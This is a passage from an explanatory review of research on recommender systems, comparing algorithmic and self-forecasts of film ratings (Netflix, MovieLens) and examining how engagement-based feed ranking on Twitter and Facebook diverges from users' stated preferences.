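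The researchers then used the model to simulate simpler recommenders. Engagement here means the chance that a member watches anything on a given day.

| Recommendations | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | −4% |
| Most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Titles picked at random | −16% |

By this estimate, factorization alone would provide two thirds of the current system's advantage over a list of popular titles. It might provide more, because the researchers used a basic, untuned version, and Rendle, Zhang and Koren found that careful tuning greatly improved factorization on film ratings. But Zielnicki and colleagues point out that members follow Netflix's recommendations partly because they trust them, and would probably stop trusting random ones, which would make the real losses larger than estimated.

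Aridor and colleagues say that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing hours on Netflix, which makes the 16% look surprisingly small. But the 16% counts days rather than hours, and the two figures also measure different things, since a member who plays *Stranger Things* from the homepage might have searched for it if it hadn't been there.

Zielnicki and colleagues also compared the viewers to whom Netflix recommends a title with average viewers who don't see it. They attribute 51.3% of the difference in viewing to the first group's greater existing interest, 6.8% to the effect a recommendation would have on anyone, and 41.9% to the extra effect it has on well-chosen viewers. If one in 1,000 average viewers would watch a film without a recommendation (an invented figure), and recommending it triples this, as the researchers found for a typical title, their percentages give roughly the following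 numbers.

| Viewers per 1,000 who watch the film | Not recommended | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Average viewers | 1 | 3 |
| Viewers Netflix chooses | 16 | 30 |

Netflix is good at finding people who are likely to watch the film, but nearly half of the 30 would not have watched it without the recommendation. The recommendation may have told them about a film they were glad to find, or the film may have been the first acceptable thing on the screen. The model treats both cases as the same bonus, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to say how much better off the recommendations make viewers.

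Aridor and colleagues come closer to answering that question with an experiment on 8.5 million subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept an old version of the recommender while the other received every improvement Netflix made. The improved version increased plays by 0.62% and viewing hours by 0.37%. People finished more titles and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up, but the average play was no better. The share of plays that earned a thumbs-up was slightly lower, as was the share that lasted at least half an hour or to the end of a shorter title. The researchers suggest that the better recommendations led people to try additional titles they liked a little less.

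### What a play can mean

An ordinary viewing record doesn't show whether someone watched a programme because they liked it or because of where it appeared on the screen. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe a feedback loop in which Netflix recommends a popular title to more people, which makes it more popular still. They acknowledge that most of their models at the time didn't account for this. Randomly varying the recommendations can help measure the effect of placement, but only Netflix can do that.

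Habit is harder to isolate. Somebody who watches a police series every evening may love it, or may put it on because she watched it yesterday. Economists have long struggled to tell whether one choice causes the next or both come from a steady taste. Zielnicki and colleagues let a viewer's tastes change with each title watched, but they were more interested in following those changes than in separating the two causes. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also report that small children in households with a shared profile distorted the recommendations by watching the same film repeatedly.

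Viewing records also cover only the titles Netflix offered. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt give the example of a member who typed "usual" into the search box, presumably looking for *The Usual Suspects*, which Netflix didn't have. The results included *Reservoir Dogs*, *Pulp Fiction* and *The Big Lebowski*. If the member had settled for *Pulp Fiction*, the viewing record would have looked the same as if it had been their first choice, and the evidence that it was a substitute would have been in the search term.

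## Whether people or algorithms better predict what a person will like

The Netflix Prize couldn't test whether a recommender system predicts people's tastes better than they do themselves, because it had no data on how much people expected to like particular items they hadn't tried. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, ran such a test on members of MovieLens, a film recommendation site.

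Before that, the evidence for the claim was indirect, and much of it was about other kinds of self-report. Explaining why one liked *Fargo*, describing the films one generally likes and predicting how many stars one would give *Heat* are different tasks, and people can be good at some and bad at others.

### Explaining a choice

In their 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little ability to report accurately why they judge and choose as they do. In one experiment, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

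People also named influences that had no effect. Some students watched a short documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job application in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers' accounts of how these details affected their liking for her correlated −0.31 with the actual effects. For how intelligent they thought she was, the correlation was 0.94, but it was 0.98 for people who hadn't read the application and only guessed how such details would affect them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people use common beliefs about what ought to matter to explain their judgments,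 without observing their own minds.

Each of those correlations is based on only five details, so −0.31 is weak evidence. Critics who reanalysed the experiment found clear signs that the women had some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

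*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the shoppers' mistake doesn't show that introspection is untrustworthy, because introspection is awareness of the deciding itself, not of causes such as the position of the stockings. This argument may vindicate introspection, but it doesn't help a company that wants to know why people chose something. Netflix members are probably no better than the shoppers at reporting how much a title's place on the homepage affected their choices.

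People who wrongly explain why they like something may still predict accurately what they will like. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own "emotions, evaluations, and plans" better than an observer does. A subscriber who watches a police series every evening can know that she will enjoy the next episode without knowing why.

### Describing general tastes

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people know what they look for when they choose. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films, each described by nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes or plot and dialogue for the films. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the actual weights, which they estimated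 from the choices. They also paid observers to study another person's choices and estimate that person's weights.

| Correlation with the estimated weights | Homes | Films |
|---|---|---|
| The person who chose | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| An observer who saw the same choices | 0.63 | 0.32 |

People therefore knew something about their own choices that an observer could not infer from the choices alone. A second study of homes gave an even higher figure, 0.86. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44.

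The conditions made it easier for participants to report how they chose, though. The researchers told them beforehand to pay attention to how they were choosing, and gave them the list of attributes. About half the people choosing homes seem to have relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Someone who can't say what *Fargo* and *The Royal Tenenbaums* have in common would have no such list. Participants also chose between descriptions of films rather than films they had watched, so the study can't show whether the attributes they looked for were the ones that would make them enjoy a film.

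### Strangers' reactions as forecasts

People might know their tastes and still be bad at imagining a future event. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, asked female students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to Time, some women saw the man's photograph and a short profile that included his age, home town and favourite film, while others saw only a score, from 1 to 100, that another student had given to her own date with the same man. The women who saw the score predicted more accurately. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation, had the same result. In both, people believed that information about the event would be more useful than somebody else's reaction to it.

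Psychologists call this use of another person's experience "surrogation." According to a National Science Foundation grant summary, follow-up studies replicated the results in Korea and found that strangers' reactions were as useful as friends', though people expected friends' reactions to be more useful.

Collaborative filtering similarly uses other people's reactions to predict a person's own, so the experiments seem to favour the algorithm. In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert made the very broad claim that another person's enjoyment is a better guide than "knowing anything about the experience itself". Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) extended the advice to eight-day cruises. But the speed-dating result comes from 25 people, and a photograph and a list of favourites give little information about a date.

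Another person's reaction is also most useful when people mostly agree. If a man is rude to everyone, a low score from one person is a good warning to others. Viewers disagree about *Napoleon Dynamite*, so one viewer's opinion of it is a poor guide to another's. Collaborative filtering deals with such disagreement by relying on people with similar tastes. In computer simulations, Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017) found that experienced people could also benefit from relying mostly on others who seemed similar to them.

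### Algorithms against friends, spouses and strangers

Early comparisons of people with recommender systems favoured people. Sinha and Swearingen (2001), in *Comparing Recommendations Made by Online Systems and Friends*, found that users' friends consistently recommended better books and films than six online systems did, including Amazon's. But the friends mostly reminded users of interests they already had, while the systems often suggested something new and unexpected.

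In later comparisons, algorithms mostly predicted better than people. In *Who predicts better?* (Krishnan, Narayanashetty and colleagues, 2008), active MovieLens members predicted another member's ratings after looking at that member's profile. Collaborative filtering was more accurate on average, though some people beat it. Bourgin, Abbott and Griffiths note in *Recommendation as Generalization* (2020) that even complete strangers could beat it when the profile was unusual.

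*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared people with an algorithm at predicting which jokes someone would find funny, a task that should have suited people. According to *It's No Joke*, which quotes a Forbes article about the experiment, 75 pairs of people took part, including spouses and close friends, and 71% of the participants had known each other for more than five years. The algorithm picked the jokes that people found funniest 61% of the time, compared with 57% for their partners. People were still reluctant to rely on the algorithm.

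Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell found a similar gap for personality in 2015. Stanford News (2015) reports that a computer using people's Facebook likes judged their personalities more accurately than most of their friends and family could, and that only spouses came close. The researchers measured accuracy by correlation with the volunteers' own answers to a personality questionnaire, which was 0.56 for the computer's judgments and 0.49 for friends' judgments. Because the volunteers' answers counted as correct, this measure could not show that the computer knew people better than they knew themselves. The computer's judgments did predict some life outcomes better than the questionnaire scores did, which comes closer to supporting that claim. But a questionnaire score for a trait such as extraversion isn't the person's own forecast of any of those outcomes.

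Algorithms can also outperform professionals. *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (Kizielewicz, 2023) describes a German news site where an algorithm was better on average than a human editor at choosing stories for readers, though the editor did better under some conditions.

In all these comparisons, people were predicting someone else's response. A wife might have predicted which jokes she would laugh at better than either her husband or the algorithm did.

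### Forecasting one's own ratings

MovieLens is a non-commercial site run by the GroupLens laboratory at the University of Minnesota. From March 2023 to May 2024, its homepage showed members film titles and asked whether they had seen each film. If they hadn't, it asked how many stars they thought they would give it and how sure they were. Members made forecasts for 26,020 member-film pairs. In 551 of these, involving 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later, with a median gap of 58 days. Chen and colleagues left out ratings entered within a day because most of them arrived within half an hour, too soon to have watched the film, so those members had probably just remembered seeing it before.

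Chen and colleagues compared the forecasts with MovieLens's own predictions and with three systems they built. The first used matrix factorization with 64 factors, and the second was a neighbourhood method using the 20 most similar films. The third combined all the available predictions with facts such as the film's genres and its number of ratings, and learned how to weigh them from other members' ratings in the study. The researchers trained the first two systems on up to 33 million ratings and updated them with everything the member had rated up to the moment of the forecast. Without this update, the correlation between factorization's predictions and the later ratings fell from 0.54 to 0.42, partly because many members had only just begun rating films.

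| Prediction | Correlation with later rating | Correlation after removing averages | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own forecast | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined system | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Neighbourhood method | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 56% |
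| Film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 62% |

Members predicted their own ratings more accurately than any of the systems did. Their predictions were only 0.02 stars too high on average, while MovieLens's were about half a star too high.

MovieLens's low correlation of 0.34 partly reflects which films were in the test. The site had drawn 445 of the 551 films from the hundred it ranked highest for each member, so its predicted ratings were all similar and barely distinguished between the films. On the 60 films from a broader sample, its correlation rose to 0.54, though the correlation for members' own forecasts also rose, to 0.84.

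The film's average rating also did poorly. Although it combined thousands of strangers' reactions, it was much less accurate than the member's own forecast. The speed-dating experiment found the opposite, but the women in it saw either a stranger's score or a profile, while a Netflix member may already have read reviews of a film and heard what friends thought. Members' forecasts may therefore have been accurate partly because they took other people's reactions into account.

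### What each forecaster can see

Chen and colleagues explain the difference by splitting a rating into four parts:

rating = common appeal + generosity + personal match + noise

Common appeal (how good people in general think the film is) and generosity (how high this member tends to rate) correspond to the baseline in matrix factorization. The factors estimate personal match, which is how much better or worse the film suits this member than the baseline suggests. Noise covers the circumstances of the viewing, such as the viewer's mood and company.

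A system with millions of ratings can estimate a film's common appeal and a member's generosity very well. It can estimate the match between the film and the member only from tastes that have already affected the member's ratings. The member has a rougher idea of what everyone else thinks, but he may know that the trailer didn't interest him, or that he loves a director whose films he has never rated. Here is an example with invented numbers, for Joe and a film he hasn't seen.

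| | Actual | System's estimate | Joe's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common appeal | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Generosity | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Personal match | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Noise | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rating | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The system is right about what people think of the film and how Joe uses the rating scale, but Joe's prediction is closer because he knows more about how well the film suits his taste. Neither Joe nor the system can predict the random variation in his rating.

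If this account is correct, members should still predict their ratings better than the systems do after the researchers subtract the film's and the member's averages from both the predictions and the later ratings. They did. Members' adjusted predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the adjusted ratings, compared with 0.47 for the best system, so their advantage didn't come only from knowing which films were good or how generously they rate.

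Members' forecasts also contained information that the systems lacked. When Chen and colleagues added the forecast to everything the combined system used, its squared error on members it hadn't been trained on fell 26%, from 0.921 to 0.685. Adding all the systems' information to the forecast and the member's stated certainty reduced the error by only 0.049, which could have been chance.

This information was mostly about the particular film. Chen and colleagues tested whether a member's earlier forecasts could also improve predictions for other films. If they could, a company could ask a few questions once, learn that a member expects more from action films than the algorithm does, and apply this to every action film afterwards. Summaries of each member's earlier forecasts, with more weight given to similar films, produced no detectable improvement, while the forecast for the film itself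 still reduced the error by 0.183. They did not test asking members to describe their tastes in writing, which might have worked better or worse.

Members' stated certainty added little predictive information. They were surest about films they expected to love or hate, and among members who forecast equally high ratings, the surest tended to be somewhat too optimistic.

### Where algorithms do as well

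The trained systems' accuracy was much closer to members' when the task was to rank one member's films. For every pair of films that a member later rated differently, Chen and colleagues checked whether the member and each system had ranked the higher-rated film first. Members got 72% of pairs right and the trained systems 64% to 67%. Only 77 members had rated enough films for this test, so the difference could be due to chance. Members clearly beat MovieLens's own predictions, which were right for 56% of pairs.

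The ordering test compares films only within one member's ratings, so it doesn't measure differences between members. Suppose Ana will give two films 5 and 4 stars, and Ben will give two others 2 and 1. A system that predicts 4 and 3 for both people orders their films correctly but fails to predict that Ben will dislike both of his. Ben could use its predictions to choose between the two films, but not to decide whether to watch either.

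Members lost their advantage on some older films. In 238 cases, a member said they hadn't seen a film they had rated at least a month, and usually years, earlier. The members' forecasts correlated 0.67 with those old ratings, compared with 0.70 for factorization and 0.73 for the neighbourhood method. These films had about twice as many ratings as those in the main test, and the members involved had typically rated almost 2,000 films, so the systems had unusually good data about both the films and the members.

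These cases also help to rule out another explanation for the main result, that people remember their forecast and later give a rating to match it, because here the ratings came before the forecasts. Some of these members may have half-remembered the film, but forecasts in the main test also remained accurate when at least six months passed before the rating. They still correlated 0.59 with the rating, compared with 0.37 for factorization.

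The systems' predictions were least accurate for rarely rated films. Among the third of films with the fewest ratings, members' forecasts correlated 0.65 with their later ratings, compared with 0.41 for factorization's predictions and 0.13 for MovieLens's. This fits the idea that people's advantage over algorithms is largest when a film has few ratings. But when members' forecasts were compared with the combined system's predictions, the pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance.

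MovieLens members had also rated some films twice, a median of three years apart. Across 1,444 of these pairs, the two ratings were identical 49% of the time and correlated 0.86. If the noise in both ratings is independent and equally large, a perfect forecast of a member's lasting opinion would correlate √0.86, or about 0.93, with either rating. Members' own forecasts correlated only 0.69. The comparison is rough because the forecasts and the repeat ratings covered different films, but it suggests that people don't fully know what they will like either.

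### How far the MovieLens result extends

Members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts, and only 2.1% of the forecasts led to a rating that could be checked. The people who answered were enthusiasts on MovieLens, a site for rating films. They may know their tastes better than a typical Netflix subscriber does, but MovieLens also had more ratings from them than most services would have, which helped the algorithms. It isn't clear whether people or algorithms would predict better for those who watch a film once a month.

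Forecasts could be checked only for films that members later rated, and those films were also unrepresentative. Members rated 10.2% of the films they expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they expected to give one. Chen and colleagues corrected for this with the kind of weighting that Schnabel and colleagues had used for missing ratings. After the correction, members' forecasts correlated 0.75 with their later ratings, while factorization's predictions correlated 0.53. The correction would fail if members tended not to record films that had disappointed them.

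Chen and colleagues did not test recommenders that use deep learning, viewing order, or language models. A system that could read reviews might learn some of what members knew about the films. Members may also have seen MovieLens's prediction elsewhere on the site, although their forecasts matched it to the nearest half star only slightly more often than they would by chance.

Like the Netflix Prize, the MovieLens test treats the rating a person later gives as the correct answer. If someone predicts that he will give a documentary five stars, and then does so even though it bored him, the test counts his prediction as perfect.

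## Ranking by behaviour against what users say they want

Few people rate the posts in a social media feed, so platforms rank posts mostly by how they expect users to behave. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying, retweeting and staying on the tweet for at least two minutes. Someone who spends two minutes on a furious argument may want more like it or may wish they had scrolled past, and the time spent doesn't show which.

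One explanation for feeds that people regret is that platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains, so they gain when users stay longer. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that even a platform that cared only about its users' happiness could build a feed they regret, if it took what they did as evidence of what they wanted.

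### Two selves and one viewing record

Kleinberg and his co-authors compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, so the host refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine.

Their model splits each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which eventually has had enough. It uses four numbers:

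- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self;
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead;
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more;
- p is the chance that an item pulls the impulsive self on to the next one, which the paper calls "moreishness".

While the reflective self still wants more, each item brings a net benefit of v − W. This phase lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the items are worth nothing to the user, who nevertheless watches another p/(1 − p) of them on average and loses W each time. Adding the two phases together gives

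items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. The user then wants about ten items per visit and gains half a unit from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness, p | Items viewed per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
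| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 13 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would last 19 items and leave the user 4 units worse off. The reflective self expects this, so the user stops visiting. Each change seems like an improvement to the platform until users suddenly quit.

The platform could also lengthen the visit from 10 items to 15 by offering content that stays worthwhile for longer. If p stays at zero and q rises to 14/15, the user views 15 items and gains 7.5. In the fourth row of the table, the user also views 15 items but gains nothing, so the platform can't tell the two cases apart by the length of the visit.

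Gripping programmes are often better programmes, so moreish content isn't always bad for people. We can represent this by letting v rise by 0.4 times p. At a moreishness of 1/2, the net benefit is then 6, which is more than the user got from content with no pull. At about 0.9, the net benefit falls to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide over only part of the range.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using small surveys to find out which part of the range a platform is in. If users in the example say they want to view ten items but view 15, the five extra items imply that p is 5/6. The platform could then decide how far to rely on its much larger store of behavioural data. But it shouldn't simply minimise unwanted viewing, because that would also fall to zero if people stopped visiting.

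### Training the feed

Users who understand roughly how a feed works can try to steer it by ignoring things they would enjoy. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how far ahead they would have to plan for this to work. In the paper's model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and the impulsive self decides for how long.

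One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. The service favours the singer's songs because they keep her listening longer. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer's songs are worth 8. If she accepts the singer's songs, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses one, she gets nothing that time but 10 every time afterwards, because the service learns that she wants calm music.

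Refusing is worthwhile only if she cares enough about later songs. If she values each song at a fraction γ of the one before, refusing pays when 10γ is more than 8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must be longer than

value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting one)

or 10/2 = 5 recommendations. A listener with a shorter horizon gives in, and the service goes on playing the singer.

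A button for showing disinterest would help her, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. Suppose pressing it lowers her utility by 1 unit and the singer's songs hold her attention twice as long as calm music does. In Shirali's model, she can then press the button and still listen to the distracting songs about half the time, so she gets 8/2 − 1 = 3 now instead of nothing.

| Value of calm music | Value of the singer's songs | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with the button |
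|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 6.5 |

The horizon is longest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one, though she also loses least by giving in then. The formula applies when so many other listeners want the singer that the service plays those songs by default. It also assumes that the service knows how each kind of listener behaves and that she knows what each song is worth to her, so real users may find it harder to steer the service.

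Some people also use their own behaviour to steer other people's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided doing so, for this reason. A reader who likes a post to help an overlooked author find an audience doesn't necessarily want to see more posts like it.

### One choice with two explanations

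Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. They could not have established this from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour doesn't determine what a person wants unless we assume something about how they make mistakes.

Take the subscriber who has a foreign documentary on her list and watches a police series. Here are two explanations, with invented values.

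| Value of the series | Value of the documentary | How she chooses | What she watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | Picks whatever has the higher value | Series, 6 against 4 |
| 4 | 6 | Halves the value of anything demanding, then picks the higher | Series, 4 against 3 |

Her choice fits both rows equally well. If the first is right, a recommender should offer her more police series. If the second is right, it might help her more by making the documentary easier to start.

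Watching a viewer on more evenings would rule out some explanations of why she picks police series, but others would always remain. If she puts on a documentary one Saturday, perhaps she undervalues demanding films only on weekdays. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that the problem remains even if an observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. For any behaviour and any set of preferences, there is some rule for choosing that would produce that behaviour from those preferences. She could, for example, hate police series and always pick what she hates most.

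That last explanation seems absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't solve the problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. If we reverse all her preferences and her rule, so that she picks the worst option instead of the best, the behaviour stays the same and the description is hardly any longer. One of the simplest explanations is that she wants exactly whatever she does, which is close to what a platform assumes when it ranks purely by engagement. This part of the argument is less formal than the theorem because a description's simplicity depends on the language it is written in.

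The result does not rule out inference that starts from reasonable assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier programs that estimated a person's preferences while also looking for particular biases, such as present bias. They also point out that people often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, so people must already share such assumptions.

Extra data can also help. For example, we could ask the subscriber on Sunday morning which programme she was gladder to have watched. But answering a question is also behaviour, and her answer shows which programme she prefers only if we assume that she makes fewer mistakes when answering than when choosing. Anyone who takes the Quickflix customers' DVD queues as their real wishes similarly assumes that people make fewer mistakes when they plan ahead. These assumptions are often sensible, but we can't derive them from the viewing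 record.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 Americans who used the site at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed.

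Participants then read both sets in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they also reported whether it was hostile to the other side and how it changed their opinion of each side.

The comparison with recent tweets matters because people choose whom to follow, and somebody who follows many angry columnists may see an angry feed even if the ranking doesn't favour anger. The table gives the difference between the ranked and recent tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much the recent tweets varied.

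| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other political side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If scores for anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the recent ones. Readers also felt sadder, more anxious and slightly happier (by 0.12 standard deviations) when reading the ranked tweets. The researchers found the same pattern when they had GPT-4 judge the tweets' content.

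The last row of the table is the direct test of whether ranking by behaviour gives people what they say they want. Overall, the ranked feed did this very slightly better than a feed of the latest tweets, but for political tweets it did worse. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so for political tweets, the feed that kept people on the site longer was not the one that better matched what they said they wanted.

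Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and hostility than Twitter's.

It also contained fewer tweets from the other political side, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in partisanship. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A conservative would get this result by saying no to tweets in which liberals insulted conservatives and yes to tweets in which conservatives insulted liberals. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from their opinions after reading Twitter's selection. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no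 longer had the extra tweets from the reader's own side.

The study used only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them. Twitter itself could choose from far more. Many people might welcome polite tweets from the other side, but the study may have included few of them. Readers also judged each tweet after seeing it, whereas a platform would have to predict their answers.

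The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time. Milli and colleagues note that Guess and colleagues (2023) changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds and found no significant effect on how they felt about the other side in general. On the other hand, a ranking that rewards anger may encourage people to write angrier tweets, and the comparison would miss that effect because those tweets would appear in the chronological feed too.

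### Quick choices and bias towards one's own group

A feed also learns from choices that people make without much thought. In psychological research, snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones. From this, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Automating Automaticity* that an algorithm trained on quick choices would favour a user's own group more than the user would on reflection.

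To test this, researchers asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds. The rest had 15 minutes and a slower clock.

People in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. For people with plenty of time, the gap was 1.4 points and of borderline significance. In a second experiment with 753 white men, the gap was 0.5 points for those in a hurry and 0.8 points for those with more time, and both could easily have been chance. The evidence that hurrying made people more biased therefore comes only from the first experiment.

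Agan and her co-authors also trained a recommender on each set of choices. The table shows how many places higher each one ranked films recommended by someone in the user's own group.

| Experiment | Trained on hurried choices | Trained on unhurried choices |
|---|---|---|
| 981 people | 2.7 | about 1 |
| 753 white men | 3.3 | 1.9 |

Ranking can turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose people choose 19% of films recommended by their own group and 18% of the others, and the films don't otherwise differ. A program that ranks films by how likely people are to choose them will put every film from the first group on top. It would do the same if the difference arose by chance, so the rankings from the second experiment are weak evidence that the men themselves were biased.

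The researchers then asked 662 American Facebook users to rate the posts by people among the first 60 items in their News Feed, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely wanted to see). Posts by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher than other posts the user wanted to see just as much. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places.

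Agan and colleagues found no detectable difference in the order of People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends. Users say they think harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, so the result fits the theory. But the researchers acknowledge that the two systems differ in many other ways. They also asked users different questions about each system. For suggested friends, they asked how familiar each person was, and a user can find someone familiar without wanting them as a friend.

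For 104 of the American users, the team also recorded which posts they had recently reacted to or commented on.

| Ten posts per user | Share from the user's own race |
|---|---|
| The ones they rated highest | 44.7% |
| The first ones Facebook showed | 50.5% |
| The last ones they interacted with | 59.9% |

Agan and colleagues think it unlikely that participants adjusted their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, because the participants didn't know the study was about race. When the team asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, nobody mentioned race. To hide a preference, participants would also have had to keep count of their ratings for each group over dozens of posts.

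On Facebook, ranking by what users said they wanted would have shown them more posts by people of other races, while on Twitter it showed them fewer posts from the other party. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately, in which case asking them to reflect wouldn't remove the preference. A survey can correct a feed only for biases that people would disown.

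### News choices in one minute

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they naturally would. The posts ranged from science and fact-checking to conspiracy theories and material from strongly partisan pages. The researchers used each person's reactions to measure revealed preference.

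To state their preferences, participants divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. The researchers recorded a gap if someone engaged with low-quality news in the first task but gave that kind of content one coin or none in the second. They judged quality partly by NewsGuard's ratings of source reliability.

The 20 participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more. Kim and her co-authors had left out four people who showed no such gap, because they wanted to interview people about it and considered its existence well established. The gap is therefore partly built into the study, and the results can't show how common it is. The two tasks also differed in ways other than reflection, since one had a one-minute timer and the other asked explicitly about an ideal.

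In the interviews, participants arranged a feed from 15 posts for one of three imaginary users, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. They put reliable sources near the top. Their feeds had less in common with a ranking by total engagement than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants' feeds contained about as much political variety as the engagement ranking, unlike the feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences. But the researchers had deliberately included posts from both sides, and choosing what a stranger should read is different from choosing what to read oneself.

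One participant described liking one conspiracy theory post and then getting many similar ones. A feed that gave less weight to a single like would avoid some of this without asking users what they want.

### The case for using behaviour

Platforms have practical reasons to rely on behaviour. Recording it requires no extra effort from users, and it covers nearly everything they see. Surveys typically produce orders of magnitude less data, according to Kleinberg and colleagues, and people mostly ignore requests for their opinion, as MovieLens members did. A system that used only survey answers would have almost no data on most users' interest in most posts.

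Behaviour is also harder to embellish. Netflix members gave documentaries five stars but watched something else. Economists have traditionally distrusted stated preferences, partly because people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. If someone says in a survey that they want balanced political coverage, then skips it every day for a year, the platform has good reason to doubt the answer.

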